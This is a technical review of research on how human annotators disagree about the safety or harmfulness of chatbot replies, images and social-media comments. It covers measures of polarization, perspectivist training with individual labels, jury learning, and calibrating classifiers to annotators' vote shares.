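Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, extended the approach to 1,000 pairs of a text prompt and the image a model generated from it. They recruited 637 raters in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Raters scored from 0 to 4 how harmful they found each pair and how harmful they thought others would find it.

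Agreement was low, with a reliability of 0.24. Groups differed modestly. A Black rater gave a higher score for personal harm than a White rater with probability 0.57, where 0.5 means no difference, and a woman gave a higher score than a man with probability 0.55. Both probabilities were closer to 0.5 when raters estimated harm to others. Some narrower groups had more distinctive views. Black Gen Z raters agreed with one another 1.39 times as much as they agreed with everyone else, while the ratio for Gen Z as a whole was 1.04.

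To see how this would affect labels, the researchers simulated panels of five. Of the 450 pairs about bias, Black, Latino and South Asian panels each flagged 24 to 28 that panels of other raters would usually pass. That is about 6% of the 450, so changing the make-up of the panel would leave most labels unchanged.

In DICES-350, the expert label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations. The experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe on 30%, and the reverse happened on only 4%. The comparison came out the opposite way for the images. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that 25% of the images were safe according to most experts but unsafe according to the diverse raters. The researchers had favoured images that divided the experts, or on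 which the experts had overruled the person who submitted them, so the 25% doesn't apply to images in general, but experts are evidently not always the stricter group.

The experts could also answer "unsure". When the researchers selected the images, they counted only "unsafe" votes, so an "unsure" vote had the same effect as a "safe" one. When they compared experts with other raters, they discarded the five pairs for which "unsure" was the most common expert answer, and they counted seven ties between "safe" and "unsafe" as "unsafe".

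For the diverse raters, "Unsure" was an option outside the 0-to-4 scale. Raters who chose it for personal harm had to give a reason: the image made no sense, they lacked the cultural context, or something else. This design is better than the one in DICES because it doesn't place doubt halfway between safe and harmful, and because researchers can use the reasons to decide whether to replace the image or find another rater.

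### Unsure people and divided groups

A conversation's overall rating can fall in the middle because many raters are unsure, or because confident raters split between safe and unsafe. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, use a measure of polarization that distinguishes the two cases. They put the answers in order and look for a second peak away from the most common answer, which is the main peak. The score is the second peak's height above the neighbouring answer on the side of the main peak, divided by the main peak's height. A single peak scores 0, and two equal peaks with nothing between them score 1.

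In the lynching conversation, 35 people said safe, 8 were unsure and 61 said unsafe, so the score is (35 − 8) / 61 = 0.44. If 8 had said safe and 35 had been unsure, the share of unsafe votes would be the same, but the score would be 0. The majority vote would also be the same, and both cases would be contested under the two-thirds rule, whereas the full three-way distribution would preserve the difference.

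Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos applied their measure to the DICES questions about bias and found little polarization in most conversations, they suspect because developers had already trained the chatbot to avoid unsafe speech. Across the four datasets they studied, gender and race helped explain polarization where it occurred. They estimate that about 20 annotators per item are enough to detect such patterns, far more than most moderation datasets have.

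The overall safety ratings show more outright conflict. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement* reports an alpha of 0.24 for DICES. If this refers to the overall rating and counts all mismatches equally, two random raters of the same conversation gave different answers about 40% of the time. Only 6% of ratings were "Unsure", so at most 12% of pairs included one. In at least 28% of pairs, therefore, one rater said safe and the other said unsafe, and these pairs account for most of the disagreement. Counting "Unsure" answers would be a poor way to find contested conversations.

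### Three causes of disagreement

A split among confident raters still has several possible explanations. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three:

- Operational failure means that an annotator misunderstood the task or carried it out badly. It calls for better training and quality control.
- Policy ambiguity means that the wording of the rules allows more than one reading. It calls for clearer rules.
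- Value pluralism means that people hold different views of what is harmful. It calls for deliberation about whose views to include.

Asking annotators to explain their labels is expensive, and people often can't say accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each annotator's rules from their labels. They first list concepts relevant to safety, such as "weaponry", and have a model mark which ones occur in each text. For DICES they added concepts for user and chatbot behaviour, such as "asks a follow-up question". They then fit a simple model to each annotator's labels. In one version, this model is a list of rules that predicts unsafe if the text contains all the concepts in any one rule, and safe otherwise. Concepts can only count towards unsafe. Comparing two annotators' lists shows where their judgments differ.

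The researchers tested the method mainly on language models acting as annotators, using two other safety datasets. It predicted their labels with 71% to 83% accuracy, but its rule lists caught only 47% to 78% of what those annotators considered unsafe. In a more direct test, the researchers told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the method recovered the difference. These results are reasonable for such simple models, but the human annotators in DICES gave only 350 labels each, and those labels are probably noisier.

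On DICES-350, Oesterling and colleagues compared each rater's rules with rules learned from the expert labels. Some raters had marked a reply unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even though the chatbot had responded safely. The researchers call this an operational failure. They used all 123 raters, apparently including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had dropped for poor work, which may have made such errors look more common. The questions may also have contributed to the errors, since Aroyo and colleagues describe several of them as being about what "the conversation" contains, not only the last reply.

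Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled these replies safe. Oesterling and colleagues count both patterns as policy ambiguity, because the policy doesn't clearly settle either case.

To study value pluralism, the researchers learned rules from the majority vote within each demographic group. In one conversation, a user argues that the Earth is flat and the chatbot responds kindly before moving on to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to rate this conversation unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Most groups had rules that identified conversations they considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. Training a classifier only on the overall majority vote leaves out those objections.

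The evidence for the three causes is weaker than the examples suggest. Changing the subject counts as policy ambiguity when individuals disagree about it and as value pluralism when age groups do, even though the objection may be the same. The researchers acknowledge that the boundary is blurry, because clarifying a rule often means choosing between values, and that their method shows what people disagree about but not why. They also looked for reasons why individuals are stricter than the experts, but in DICES-350 the crowd was usually more lenient, so the method leaves most of the gap unexplained. The method allows only safe and unsafe labels, so it can't treat unsure ratings as a separate category.

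### Which disagreements belong in the middle

Even so, the three causes are useful for deciding what a middle category should contain. Operational failures don't belong there. If a rater judged the user's words instead of the chatbot's, labeling the conversation "contested" would record a mistake as an opinion. Clearer instructions and test questions would help more.

When the policy is ambiguous, a middle label makes sense as a temporary flag. Annotators could use it to mark replies that change the subject, and the policy writers could then decide whether such replies are safe and have them relabelled. If the flag becomes permanent, a classifier trained on the data will learn to reproduce the gap in the policy.

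Value pluralism is the best reason for a permanent middle category. The label should come from many people's votes, with a record of who disagreed, so that developers can use methods such as jury learning, which lets them choose whose simulated votes count. It is better to record an individual's "unsure" as a separate answer, along with the reason for it.

A developer could write the clearer rule first, then see how much disagreement remains. For the lynching conversation, the policy could state whether a chatbot may cheerfully play along with a reference to racist violence. DICES has no second round of ratings under a revised policy, so nobody knows how much of the gap between Black and White raters would remain. Röttger and colleagues' experiment suggests that detailed guidelines could remove much of it.

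## The Learning with Disagreements shared tasks: predicting annotators instead of one verdict

DICES keeps every rater's answer, and supporters of perspectivism want to train and test models on all such answers. Since 2021, researchers have run three public competitions for this purpose, called Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi). Competing systems must predict how annotators divide, either in addition to the winning label or instead of it.

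### Keeping every label

In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) set out perspectivism as a programme for machine learning. In its weak version, researchers collect many opinions on each item but reduce them to one label, for example by giving more weight to reliable annotators. In its strong version, they keep all the labels through training and testing. The easiest way is to copy an item into the training data once for every label it received, so a comment with three unsafe votes and two safe votes appears five times.

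Basile and colleagues advise using at least 12 annotators for a yes/no question so that a majority can be statistically significant, though this would still require a split of about ten to two. They want annotators to come from varied backgrounds and to state how confident they are. They also endorse the Perspectivist Data Manifesto, whose signatories call on researchers to publish individual labels. They admit that this costs more, that standard training methods can't use the extra labels directly, and that models are harder to score when there is no single right answer.

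### Three competitions and their scores

The LeWiDi organisers have changed both the datasets and the scoring since the first edition.

| Edition | Datasets | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Six, covering language and images, with humour as the only subjective task | F1 and cross-entropy |
| 2023 | Four: hate speech about Brexit, misogyny in Arabic, abuse of chatbots, offensive tweets | Cross-entropy, with F1 as extra information |
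| 2025 | Four: sarcasm, irony, paraphrases, logical inference | Distances from the annotators' answers |

The 2023 edition is the closest to content moderation. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes its datasets, which differ greatly in who labelled them. Three Muslim immigrants in the UK and a control group of three other people labelled all 1,120 Brexit tweets. More than 800 crowd workers split the labelling of the 10,753 offensive-language tweets, and only 42% of those tweets got a unanimous label.

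Cross-entropy, the main score that year, compares a model's probabilities with the annotators' vote shares:

CE = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ qᵢₖ ln pᵢₖ

As in the Brier score, p is the model's probability for a category and q is the share of annotators who chose it. Lower is better, but a perfect prediction scores 0 only if the annotators were unanimous. When they split three to two, the lowest possible score is 0.67, which makes scores hard to compare across datasets. The best system scored 0.185 on chatbot abuse and 0.472 on offensive tweets. Judging by how often annotators split, the lowest possible averages were at most 0.10 and about 0.34, so most of the gap between the two scores came from greater disagreement among the annotators of the tweets.

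Cross-entropy also penalises misplaced certainty without limit. If a model gives a category zero probability and one annotator chose it, the score is infinite unless the organisers substitute a small number for the zero. A baseline that always predicted the most common label scored 7.385 on the offensive tweets.

F1 has a different weakness. On items where annotators split roughly evenly, the 14 best systems got the hard label wrong 46% of the time. The organisers broke ties at random, so no system could have avoided all of these errors.

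The top two systems in 2023 trained on soft labels, but so did some of the worst. None of the seven best teams submitted a paper, so it is unclear why their systems did better.

### Predicting the crowd and predicting each person

By 2025 the organisers had dropped both scores. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) defines two tasks. In Task A, a system predicts the distribution of labels for an item. In Task B, it receives an annotator's ID and predicts the label that annotator gave.

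For Task A with unordered categories, the main measure is the Manhattan distance, Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|. With two labels this is twice the error in the predicted share, so a system that predicts 80% when 60% of annotators said yes scores 0.4. Ordered scales use the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the levels are. If everyone rated a reply 1 for sarcasm, a prediction that everyone would choose 2 has a distance of 1, and a prediction that everyone would choose 6 has a distance of 5. For categories, Task B uses the share of wrong predictions, and for ordered ratings it uses the average error as a fraction of the scale's range.

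None of the four datasets is about harmful content. The two closest are a dataset of 18,778 social media exchanges in nine languages, labelled for irony, and one of about 7,000 replies, rated from 1 to 6 for sarcasm.

| Task and measure | Best system | Most frequent answer | Random answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony, distribution (Manhattan) | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.687 |
| Irony, individuals (error rate) | 0.289 | 0.316 | 0.499 |
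| Sarcasm, distribution (Wasserstein) | 0.746 | 1.170 | 1.543 |
| Sarcasm, individuals (error as a fraction of the range) | 0.156 | 0.239 | 0.352 |

On irony, the best system's estimate of the vote share was off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline. It predicted individual answers only slightly better than the baseline, and no other team beat the baseline significantly. The gains were larger on sarcasm, where the best system missed an individual's rating by about 0.8 points, compared with 1.2 for the baseline.

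The three best teams overall predicted individual annotators' answers first, then added them up to get the distribution. The winner gave a language model as many of an annotator's past labels as possible. These examples greatly improved its predictions, while demographic information made almost no difference.

Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, came second by showing GPT-4o ten past labels from each annotator. They noticed that models often predicted that everyone would agree about an exchange that looked straightforward. In one example, someone reminisces about coins that could once pay for a day's living, and another user replies, "How old are you?" More than half of the annotators thought the reply was ironic, although the first post gives no obvious reason for irony.

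### One output per annotator

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) tested the design with a separate head for each annotator, which later did badly on HateXplain's contested posts. BERT turns a post into a list of 768 numbers, and each annotator's head converts that list into the probability that this person would call the post hateful. In training, only the heads of people who labelled the post contribute to the error, but the correction also adjusts the part of the model that all heads share. Each head therefore benefits from posts that other people labelled. For a new post, the model takes the majority of the heads' predictions.

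The researchers used 27,665 posts from Gab, with 18 annotators and about three labels per post. Their model predicted the majority label with an F1 of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority votes. Its precision was higher (59% versus 50%), but its recall was lower (60% versus 69%). A platform mainly concerned about missing hate speech might therefore prefer the majority-vote model, or label a post hateful even if fewer than half of the heads predict "hateful". Training 18 complete models, one per annotator, took seven times as long and gave an F1 of only 53.5.

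The heads also provide a measure of uncertainty. If a share v of them predict "hateful", the variance is v(1 − v), which is 0 when all the heads agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. The variance averaged 0.05 when the model was right and 0.17 when it was wrong, and it tracked the annotators' disagreement better than the ordinary model's confidence did. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest sending divided cases to human moderators, or treating an uncertain "not hateful" prediction as hateful. The second option in effect applies strict mode to a middle category that the model creates.

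The design needs many labels from each annotator. In a dataset about emotions, 29 of the 82 annotators had fewer than 1,000 training labels, and the heads did worse than the ordinary model on four of six emotions. Without those 29 annotators, the heads did better on four of six, though the ranges of results largely overlapped. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups annotators who tend to agree.

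### Choosing a jury

When 18 heads have equal votes, the outcome depends on whom the researchers happened to hire. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the person who builds the classifier choose whose judgement counts. Their example is a classifier for toxic comments, and it works in four steps:

1. The builder allocates 12 seats by characteristics recorded in the dataset, such as gender, race, politics or being a parent. For the comment "People like you shouldn't be allowed to have kids", half of the seats might go to parents.
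2. A model predicts how toxic each eligible annotator would find the comment, from 0 to 4. It uses the text, the groups the annotator belongs to, and what it has learned from that person's past ratings.
3. The program draws 12 annotators who match the seats and averages their predicted ratings.
4. It repeats the draw many times and takes the median of the juries' averages. A result above 1 counts as toxic.

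The builder can also see how many of the juries would have decided differently and the smallest change of seats that would reverse the decision. The seats can depend on the topic. For example, a jury that judges a comment about women can include more women.

Gordon and colleagues trained the model on 107,620 comments with ratings from 17,280 people. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that makes one prediction for everybody. A version given people's groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from modeling individuals. This is consistent with the weak demographic signal in DICES and the winning team's experience in LeWiDi. The standard model was least accurate for Black annotators, with an error of 1.12, which jury learning reduced to 0.65.

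The researchers then asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 juries they could analyse averaged 2.9 times as many non-White members as the pool behind the standard classifier, and they changed 14% of that classifier's decisions. The choice of jury therefore matters, but we can't tell whether the new decisions were better because there was no agreed answer to compare them with.

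The model only predicts what past annotators would say, so no real jury reviews the content. The builder also makes the final decision about who is on the simulated jury. In Gordon and colleagues' main example, the founder of a social network consults its members, but the method doesn't require this. A builder could instead fill the jury with people who rarely find anything toxic. The researchers accordingly describe the method as progress "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor".

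### Arabic comments about women

Predicting votes more accurately on average does not necessarily help to find contested posts. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, tested vote prediction and the detection of contested comments separately. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect labelled the comments in that dialect as sexist or not. The annotators disagreed on 34% of the comments.

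The researchers trained two Arabic variants of BERT in three ways: on majority votes, on vote shares (soft labels), and with a separate output head for each annotator. All three methods predicted the majority equally well, with an average F1 of about 0.75 over the two classes. The average Manhattan distance from the annotators' votes was 0.51 with majority labels, 0.49 with soft labels and 0.47 with separate heads. But only five of the 16 comparisons with majority labels were statistically significant, and in one of those the distance increased.

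Soft labels brought the predictions closer to the annotators on contested comments in seven of eight comparisons, and moved them further away on unanimous comments in six of eight. One would expect this if a model simply became less certain about everything. For example, if its estimate that a comment is sexist drops from 95% to 80%, the Manhattan distance falls from 0.57 to 0.27 when two of the three annotators called the comment sexist, but rises from 0.10 to 0.40 when all three did.

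Neither method reliably identified the contested comments. The researchers counted a comment as predicted to be contested if the model's estimate came to one or two sexist votes out of three. Marking every comment as contested would give an F1 for contested comments of 0.40 to 0.51, depending on the test set. Only three of the 16 results for soft labels and separate heads beat this, all from soft-label models that marked too many comments as contested. The models with separate heads marked about the right number or somewhat too few, but often marked the wrong ones.

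Bazaid and Zubiaga also checked how often a model rated a random contested comment as more divisive than a random unanimous one, where guessing would give 50%. The trained models did so 58% to 67% of the time, and a simple classifier based on word counts did so 59% to 60% of the time. The rate was 54% to 62% for GPT-5.6 Terra, a general language model prompted to estimate the annotators' votes.

This result is less encouraging than the one on Gab, but the two are compatible, because a measure can track disagreement better than other measures and still be too weak to pick out individual comments.

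As with HateXplain, panels of only three annotators also limit how well any model can do. If 10% of all possible annotators would call a comment sexist, a panel of three will still split 27% of the time. If half of them would, the panel will be unanimous 25% of the time. These models are poor at picking out contested comments for a platform to send to human reviewers, but they might do better on a test with larger panels.

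### Objections to perspectivism

Basile and colleagues accept that some disagreement is noise from inattention or negligence, and they list separating errors from opinions as an unsolved problem. Excluding annotators who often disagree with the rest would remove minority views along with the errors. Fleisig and colleagues instead recommend checking whether annotators give the same answer when they see an item again, and they describe using test items with an obvious label.

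Bazaid and Zubiaga tested their annotators with clear cases and repeated comments. Every annotator got at least 95% of the clear cases right, and when a comment reappeared in a later batch, annotators gave it the same label 93% of the time on average. Two different annotators agreed on only 77% of comments. If the 96 repeated comments were typical, momentary carelessness explains only a small part of the disagreement. In the Brexit tweets, whenever the two groups of annotators were completely opposed, the Muslim immigrants saw hate and the control group did not, whereas random errors would have gone in both directions.

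A more serious problem is that the annotators may not represent the people affected. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, concludes that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective. Publishing the individual labels reveals the outvoted views, but not the views of people who were never asked. For the Arabic comments, each panel consisted of two men and one woman, all aged 20 to 31. The men could always outvote the woman on what counts as sexism, and even when her label is kept, one young woman represents a whole country. Jury learning can give an underrepresented group more seats on the jury, but only if the dataset includes enough annotators from that group.

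Fleisig and colleagues propose recruiting more people from underrepresented groups and limiting how many items each person labels. They also warn that such work can burden minorities who get little in return. Even with better recruitment, it is uncertain how well a model could predict the views of a new annotator, because every annotator in the 2025 test sets had also appeared in the training data.

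Finally, even after collecting many opinions, a platform needs a rule for what to remove. One option is to filter content differently for each user. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) takes this approach and treats each annotation as a valid expression of one person's perspective. Fleisig and colleagues argue that this still leaves the question of when personalisation is appropriate, because it could also feed people misinformation they already believe. Hiding a hateful post from its target also doesn't stop other people from reading it.

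For posts that everyone can see, perspectivists can answer that majority voting is also a choice about whose opinion counts, though one that people rarely discuss. If a model keeps the individual predictions until the last step, a platform can change the rule for combining them without collecting new labels. That is an advantage, but the platform still has to decide which rule to use. Fleisig and colleagues criticise perspectivist researchers for often avoiding that question. They describe options ranging from equal votes for everyone to decisions by experts, and they count lived experience as a form of expertise.

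### Vote shares compared with a middle category

Suppose six annotators label three tweets as hateful or not. As with the Brexit tweets, three of the annotators belong to the group under attack and three do not. A dataset could add a middle category, "contested", for tweets on which fewer than five annotators agree.

| | Tweet A | Tweet B | Tweet C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hateful" votes in the targeted group | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
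| "Hateful" votes in the control group | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Share of "hateful" votes | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| Middle category | Contested | Contested | Contested |

With only the middle category, a platform must treat all three tweets the same, whether it uses strict or loose mode. With the vote shares, it could set the threshold for removal at 40% and leave C up. But A and B have the same share, and only the individual votes show that A divides the targeted group from everyone else. Six people are too few to prove much about a single tweet, but a pattern across hundreds of tweets would be informative.

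Anyone with the individual votes can work out the shares and the middle category, but can't recover the votes from either of those. However, a middle label such as "unclear without the thread" can give a reason, which yes/no votes don't. Fleisig and colleagues recommend offering annotators an "unsure" option and space for comments, which would add this information to the individual votes.

A middle label is also much cheaper, because a single annotator can apply it, and it reveals less about the annotators. Fleisig and colleagues point out that richer data makes people's privacy harder to protect, and a file linking someone's age, gender and religion to hundreds of their opinions could identify that person.

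## Cyberbullying severity: does keeping annotators' disagreement improve calibration?

A model trained on vote shares learns how divided the annotators were, so its probabilities should be more realistic than those of a model trained on majority votes. But a developer can also train on majority votes and correct the probabilities afterwards, which is much cheaper. Bisharat and colleagues compared the two approaches on Instagram comments that five people had graded for severity. Whether a model's probabilities match the way annotators split is a separate question from whether the model makes better decisions, such as which comments to escalate to a moderator.

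### Five annotators and four levels

The dataset contains 106,618 comments from 430 Instagram threads, and most of the comments are harmless. Five crowd workers graded each comment as not cyberbullying, mild, moderate or severe. In their rubric, mild covered mildly offensive attacks, moderate covered intense abuse such as attacks on someone's core values, and severe covered threats, self-harm, blackmail and stalking.

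At least three of the five annotators saw cyberbullying in 11,310 comments. Bisharat and colleagues studied the 9,553 of these in which one severity level got more votes than any other. That level was mild for 5,137 comments, moderate for 3,929 and severe for 487.

All five annotators chose the same level for only 392 comments, or 4.1%. In a fifth of the comments, no level had more than two votes. Detailed guidelines produced high agreement in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, but their annotators only had to say yes or no, while the annotators here had to grade degrees of harm. Most disagreements were small, with 69% of conflicting label pairs only one level apart.

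The models' targets are somewhat less divided than the 4.1% suggests. The researchers dropped "not cyberbullying" votes when calculating them, so a comment with three mild votes and two "not cyberbullying" votes counts as 100% mild. At least 11% of the comments have a target that puts 100% on one severity level.

Alpha also depends on which comments and votes are included. It was 0.32 for all the comments on the four-level scale, because annotators agreed that most comments were harmless. For the 9,553 study comments, it fell to 0.19 on the three severity levels, and to 0.09 with the "not cyberbullying" votes put back. The last figure is low partly because the selection kept only comments on which such votes were in the minority, so they mostly count as disagreements.

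### Why ECE misleads when people disagree

Researchers usually measure calibration with expected calibration error (ECE), which compares a model's confidence with how often it predicts the majority label. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) showed that ECE penalises a model for correctly predicting how annotators disagree. Suppose that for each of 100 comments, 60% of all possible annotators would choose "moderate" and 40% would choose "severe". A model that predicts exactly these shares always gets the majority label right but is only 60% confident, so its ECE is 0.40. A model that gives "moderate" a probability of 100% gets a perfect ECE of 0.

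Baan and colleagues tested this on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An earlier panel of five had disagreed on every item. An "oracle" that gave the real vote shares as its predictions had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of the language model RoBERTa.

They propose comparing the model's predictions with the annotators' votes on each item. Their strictest measure, DistCE, is half the Manhattan distance used in LeWiDi, which is the share of the model's probability that would have to move to other labels to match the votes. EntCE compares how evenly the model spreads its probability with how evenly the annotators' votes are spread. RankCS is the share of items on which the model ranks the labels in the same order as the votes do. The oracle gets a perfect score on all three.

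Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but DistCE improved only from 0.26 to 0.22 and RankCS stayed at 0.62. Scaling produced fewer very bad predictions, but also fewer that matched the votes almost exactly. ECE can even improve while predictions move further from the annotators' votes. For one method in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026), temperature scaling lowered ECE from 0.193 to 0.079 but increased the Jensen–Shannon divergence between predictions and votes from 0.490 to 0.528.

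The majority label causes the problem, so one remedy is to keep ECE but compare confidence with a different label. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) use the label of a randomly drawn annotator for each item. The model in the example that reports 60% confidence is then right 60% of the time, so its ECE is 0. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026) adapts ECE to soft labels in binary tasks.

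Even with a better target, ECE can't show whether a model distinguishes one comment from another. A model that gives every comment the average split for the whole dataset would have an ECE close to 0. The Brier score against the vote shares penalises such a model, and Bisharat and colleagues use it as one of their main measures.

### Two models that differ only in their labels

All the models Bisharat and colleagues trained are versions of DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, and most read each comment together with the five before it. For the main comparison, they built a classifier with two outputs, one for whether a comment is worse than mild and one for whether it is severe. They trained one copy on majority labels and another on vote shares. Both copies had the same architecture, comments and training settings, so any difference in the results should come from the labels.

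The researchers divided the data into ten parts and tested each model on threads it had not trained on. A model trained on vote shares has an advantage when tested against vote shares, so they gave both models the same final adjustment, which also used vote shares. In another check, they hid one vote per comment during training and adjustment, then measured how well each model predicted it. The model trained on vote shares scored better in all ten parts, though only by 0.009 on the Brier score.

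### From 0.294 to 0.137

The table follows the Brier score as the researchers used more information. It starts with the copy trained on majority labels.

| Step | Brier score | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.294 | 0% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.182 | 50% |
| 12-parameter map, fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| 12-parameter map, fitted to vote shares | 0.144 | 67% |
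| Training on vote shares, then the same map | 0.137 | 70% |
| Estimated noise floor | 0.069 | 100% |

Temperature scaling works on the raw scores that a classifier produces for each label before it turns them into probabilities. It divides every score by one number, the temperature T:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zₖ is the score for level k. If the scores for mild, moderate and severe are 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4% with T = 1, and 63%, 23% and 14% with T = 2. A higher temperature makes the model less confident but never changes the order of the labels. Developers usually choose the T that makes the majority labels of some held-out items most probable.

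If three annotators called a comment mild and two called it moderate, the higher temperature lowers the comment's Brier score from 0.14 to 0.05. But it also gives "severe" a 14% chance, although nobody chose it, because temperature is a single number and can't move probability towards a particular label.

A 12-parameter map takes the logarithms of the model's three probabilities, multiplies them by a 3 × 3 grid of fitted numbers, adds another fitted number for each level, and converts the results back into probabilities. It can therefore learn typical patterns of dissent. When most annotators called a comment mild, for instance, 96% of the dissenting votes were for moderate and almost none were for severe.

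The noise floor exists because five votes are only a sample. If 60% of all possible annotators would say moderate and 40% severe, a panel of five will have exactly three moderate and two severe votes only 35% of the time. Even a model that predicted the true shares exactly would therefore often differ from the observed ones. The estimate of 0.069 is probably too low, because it treats the observed shares as the true ones, which understates the noise by about a fifth. Correcting this would put the floor at about 0.086. Bisharat and colleagues add that a model may not be able to get that close from the text alone.

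Half of the possible improvement comes from temperature scaling, which uses no information about disagreement. The original majority-trained model was overconfident. When both models are temperature-scaled, retraining on vote shares improves the score by only 0.007. Without temperature scaling, the retrained model scores 0.155, worse than the 0.144 the majority-trained model scores with it.

Fitting to the annotators' votes helps even without the map's 12 parameters. A single temperature fitted to vote shares scores 0.161, compared with 0.182 for one fitted to majority labels. Switching from majority labels to vote shares improves the score by about 0.02 with either adjustment, and switching from the temperature to the map improves it by slightly less. Bisharat and colleagues credit most of the benefit to the map's extra parameters, but they compare a temperature fitted to vote shares with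 a map fitted to majority labels.

Much of the improvement comes from matching how annotators tend to divide over mild or moderate comments in general, rather than from predicting the split on each comment. A lookup table that gives every comment the average split for its predicted level scored 0.154, about the same as the retrained model without the map. Qwen3.6-27B, a general language model that had seen none of the labels, improved from 0.342 to 0.149 with the map. All of the models did worst on unanimous comments, with Brier scores of 0.32 to 0.34, and best on three-to-two splits, with 0.06 to 0.07. Bazaid and Zubiaga likewise found that soft labels helped on contested Arabic comments and hurt on unanimous ones.

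### Irony and abuse of chatbots

The researchers repeated the steps on two other datasets. EPIC has two labels, ironic and not ironic, while ConvAbuse has five levels for abuse directed at chatbots. The table shows how much of the possible improvement each step achieved.

| Dataset | Temperature scaling | Map fitted to vote shares | Training on vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram comments | 50% | 67% | 70% |
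| EPIC | 63% | 63% | 67% |
| ConvAbuse | 27% | 22% | 32% |

Temperature scaling gave the largest improvement on all three datasets, and retraining added a little. The map helped only on the Instagram comments and did slightly worse than a single temperature on ConvAbuse. On ConvAbuse, temperature scaling recovered most of what any of the methods could, but about 70% of the gap remained. Bisharat and colleagues nevertheless write that it recovered most of the gap on all three datasets.

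EPIC also records the annotators' gender, and men's and women's majority labels differed on 26% of its items. Training on vote shares brought the model closer to both groups than the map alone did, by 0.007 for men and 0.005 for women. The model still matched men's votes better, and the gap between the groups barely changed (0.037 before and 0.038 after). A single prediction per item can't match both groups when they disagree.

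### Do other studies agree?

Two other studies from 2026 support the finding that adjustments should use individual votes. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) fitted one temperature to majority labels and another to vote shares for nine combinations of model and dataset. The vote-share temperature always gave the better Brier score, by an average of 0.079 on ChaosNLI and 0.003 on pictures of objects, where people rarely disagree. The equivalent difference for the Instagram comments was 0.021. The ChaosNLI figure may be inflated, because Dogah fitted the vote-share temperature on ChaosNLI itself and the majority-label temperature on separate validation data, which probably hadn't been selected for disagreement.

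Tao and colleagues explain why majority labels produce temperatures that are too low. If annotators split 70 to 30 on a group of similar items, the majority label is the same for all of them, so the best fit to those labels is a probability near 100%. In their simulation, temperature scaling cut the ECE against majority labels from 3.3% to 1.1%, but raised it against random annotators' labels from 6.3% to 9.6%.

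On ChaosNLI, they measured ECE against random annotators' labels and found 27.8% for an unadjusted RoBERTa model. A temperature fitted to majority labels reduced it to 10.6%, and one fitted to vote shares reduced it to 3.2%. These ECE results make the votes look more important than they do in Bisharat and colleagues' results, but the Brier score improvements divide in similar proportions. The majority-label temperature improved the Brier score by 0.113, and the 12-parameter map fitted to vote shares improved it by another 0.027. Correcting overconfidence thus provided about four-fifths of the total improvement, compared with three-quarters on the Instagram comments.

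There is less agreement about retraining. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, argue that training on vote shares should become the default. They measured how far predictions were from the annotators' votes with KL divergence, which heavily penalises a model for giving little probability to a label that people chose. Training on vote shares reduced this divergence by 13% on ChaosNLI, 16% on politeness ratings and 32% on ambiguous pictures. They report an average reduction of 32%, but these three figures average 20%. They did not calibrate the models trained on majority labels, so temperature scaling those models might have produced part of this improvement.

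Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, did include temperature scaling, and it barely helped. On ChaosNLI, the Brier score was 0.118 with majority labels, 0.113 after temperature scaling and 0.079 with soft labels. The model trained on majority labels needed a temperature of only about 1.05, so it had little overconfidence to correct. One likely reason is that Kohli kept the version of each model with the lowest validation loss, whereas Bisharat and colleagues trained every model for eight passes through the data. Longer training on majority labels tends to make a model overconfident. (Kohli's study also illustrates the problem with ECE. Measured against majority labels, ECE was 0.036 for the hard-label model and 0.098 for the soft-label model, which matched the annotators much better.)

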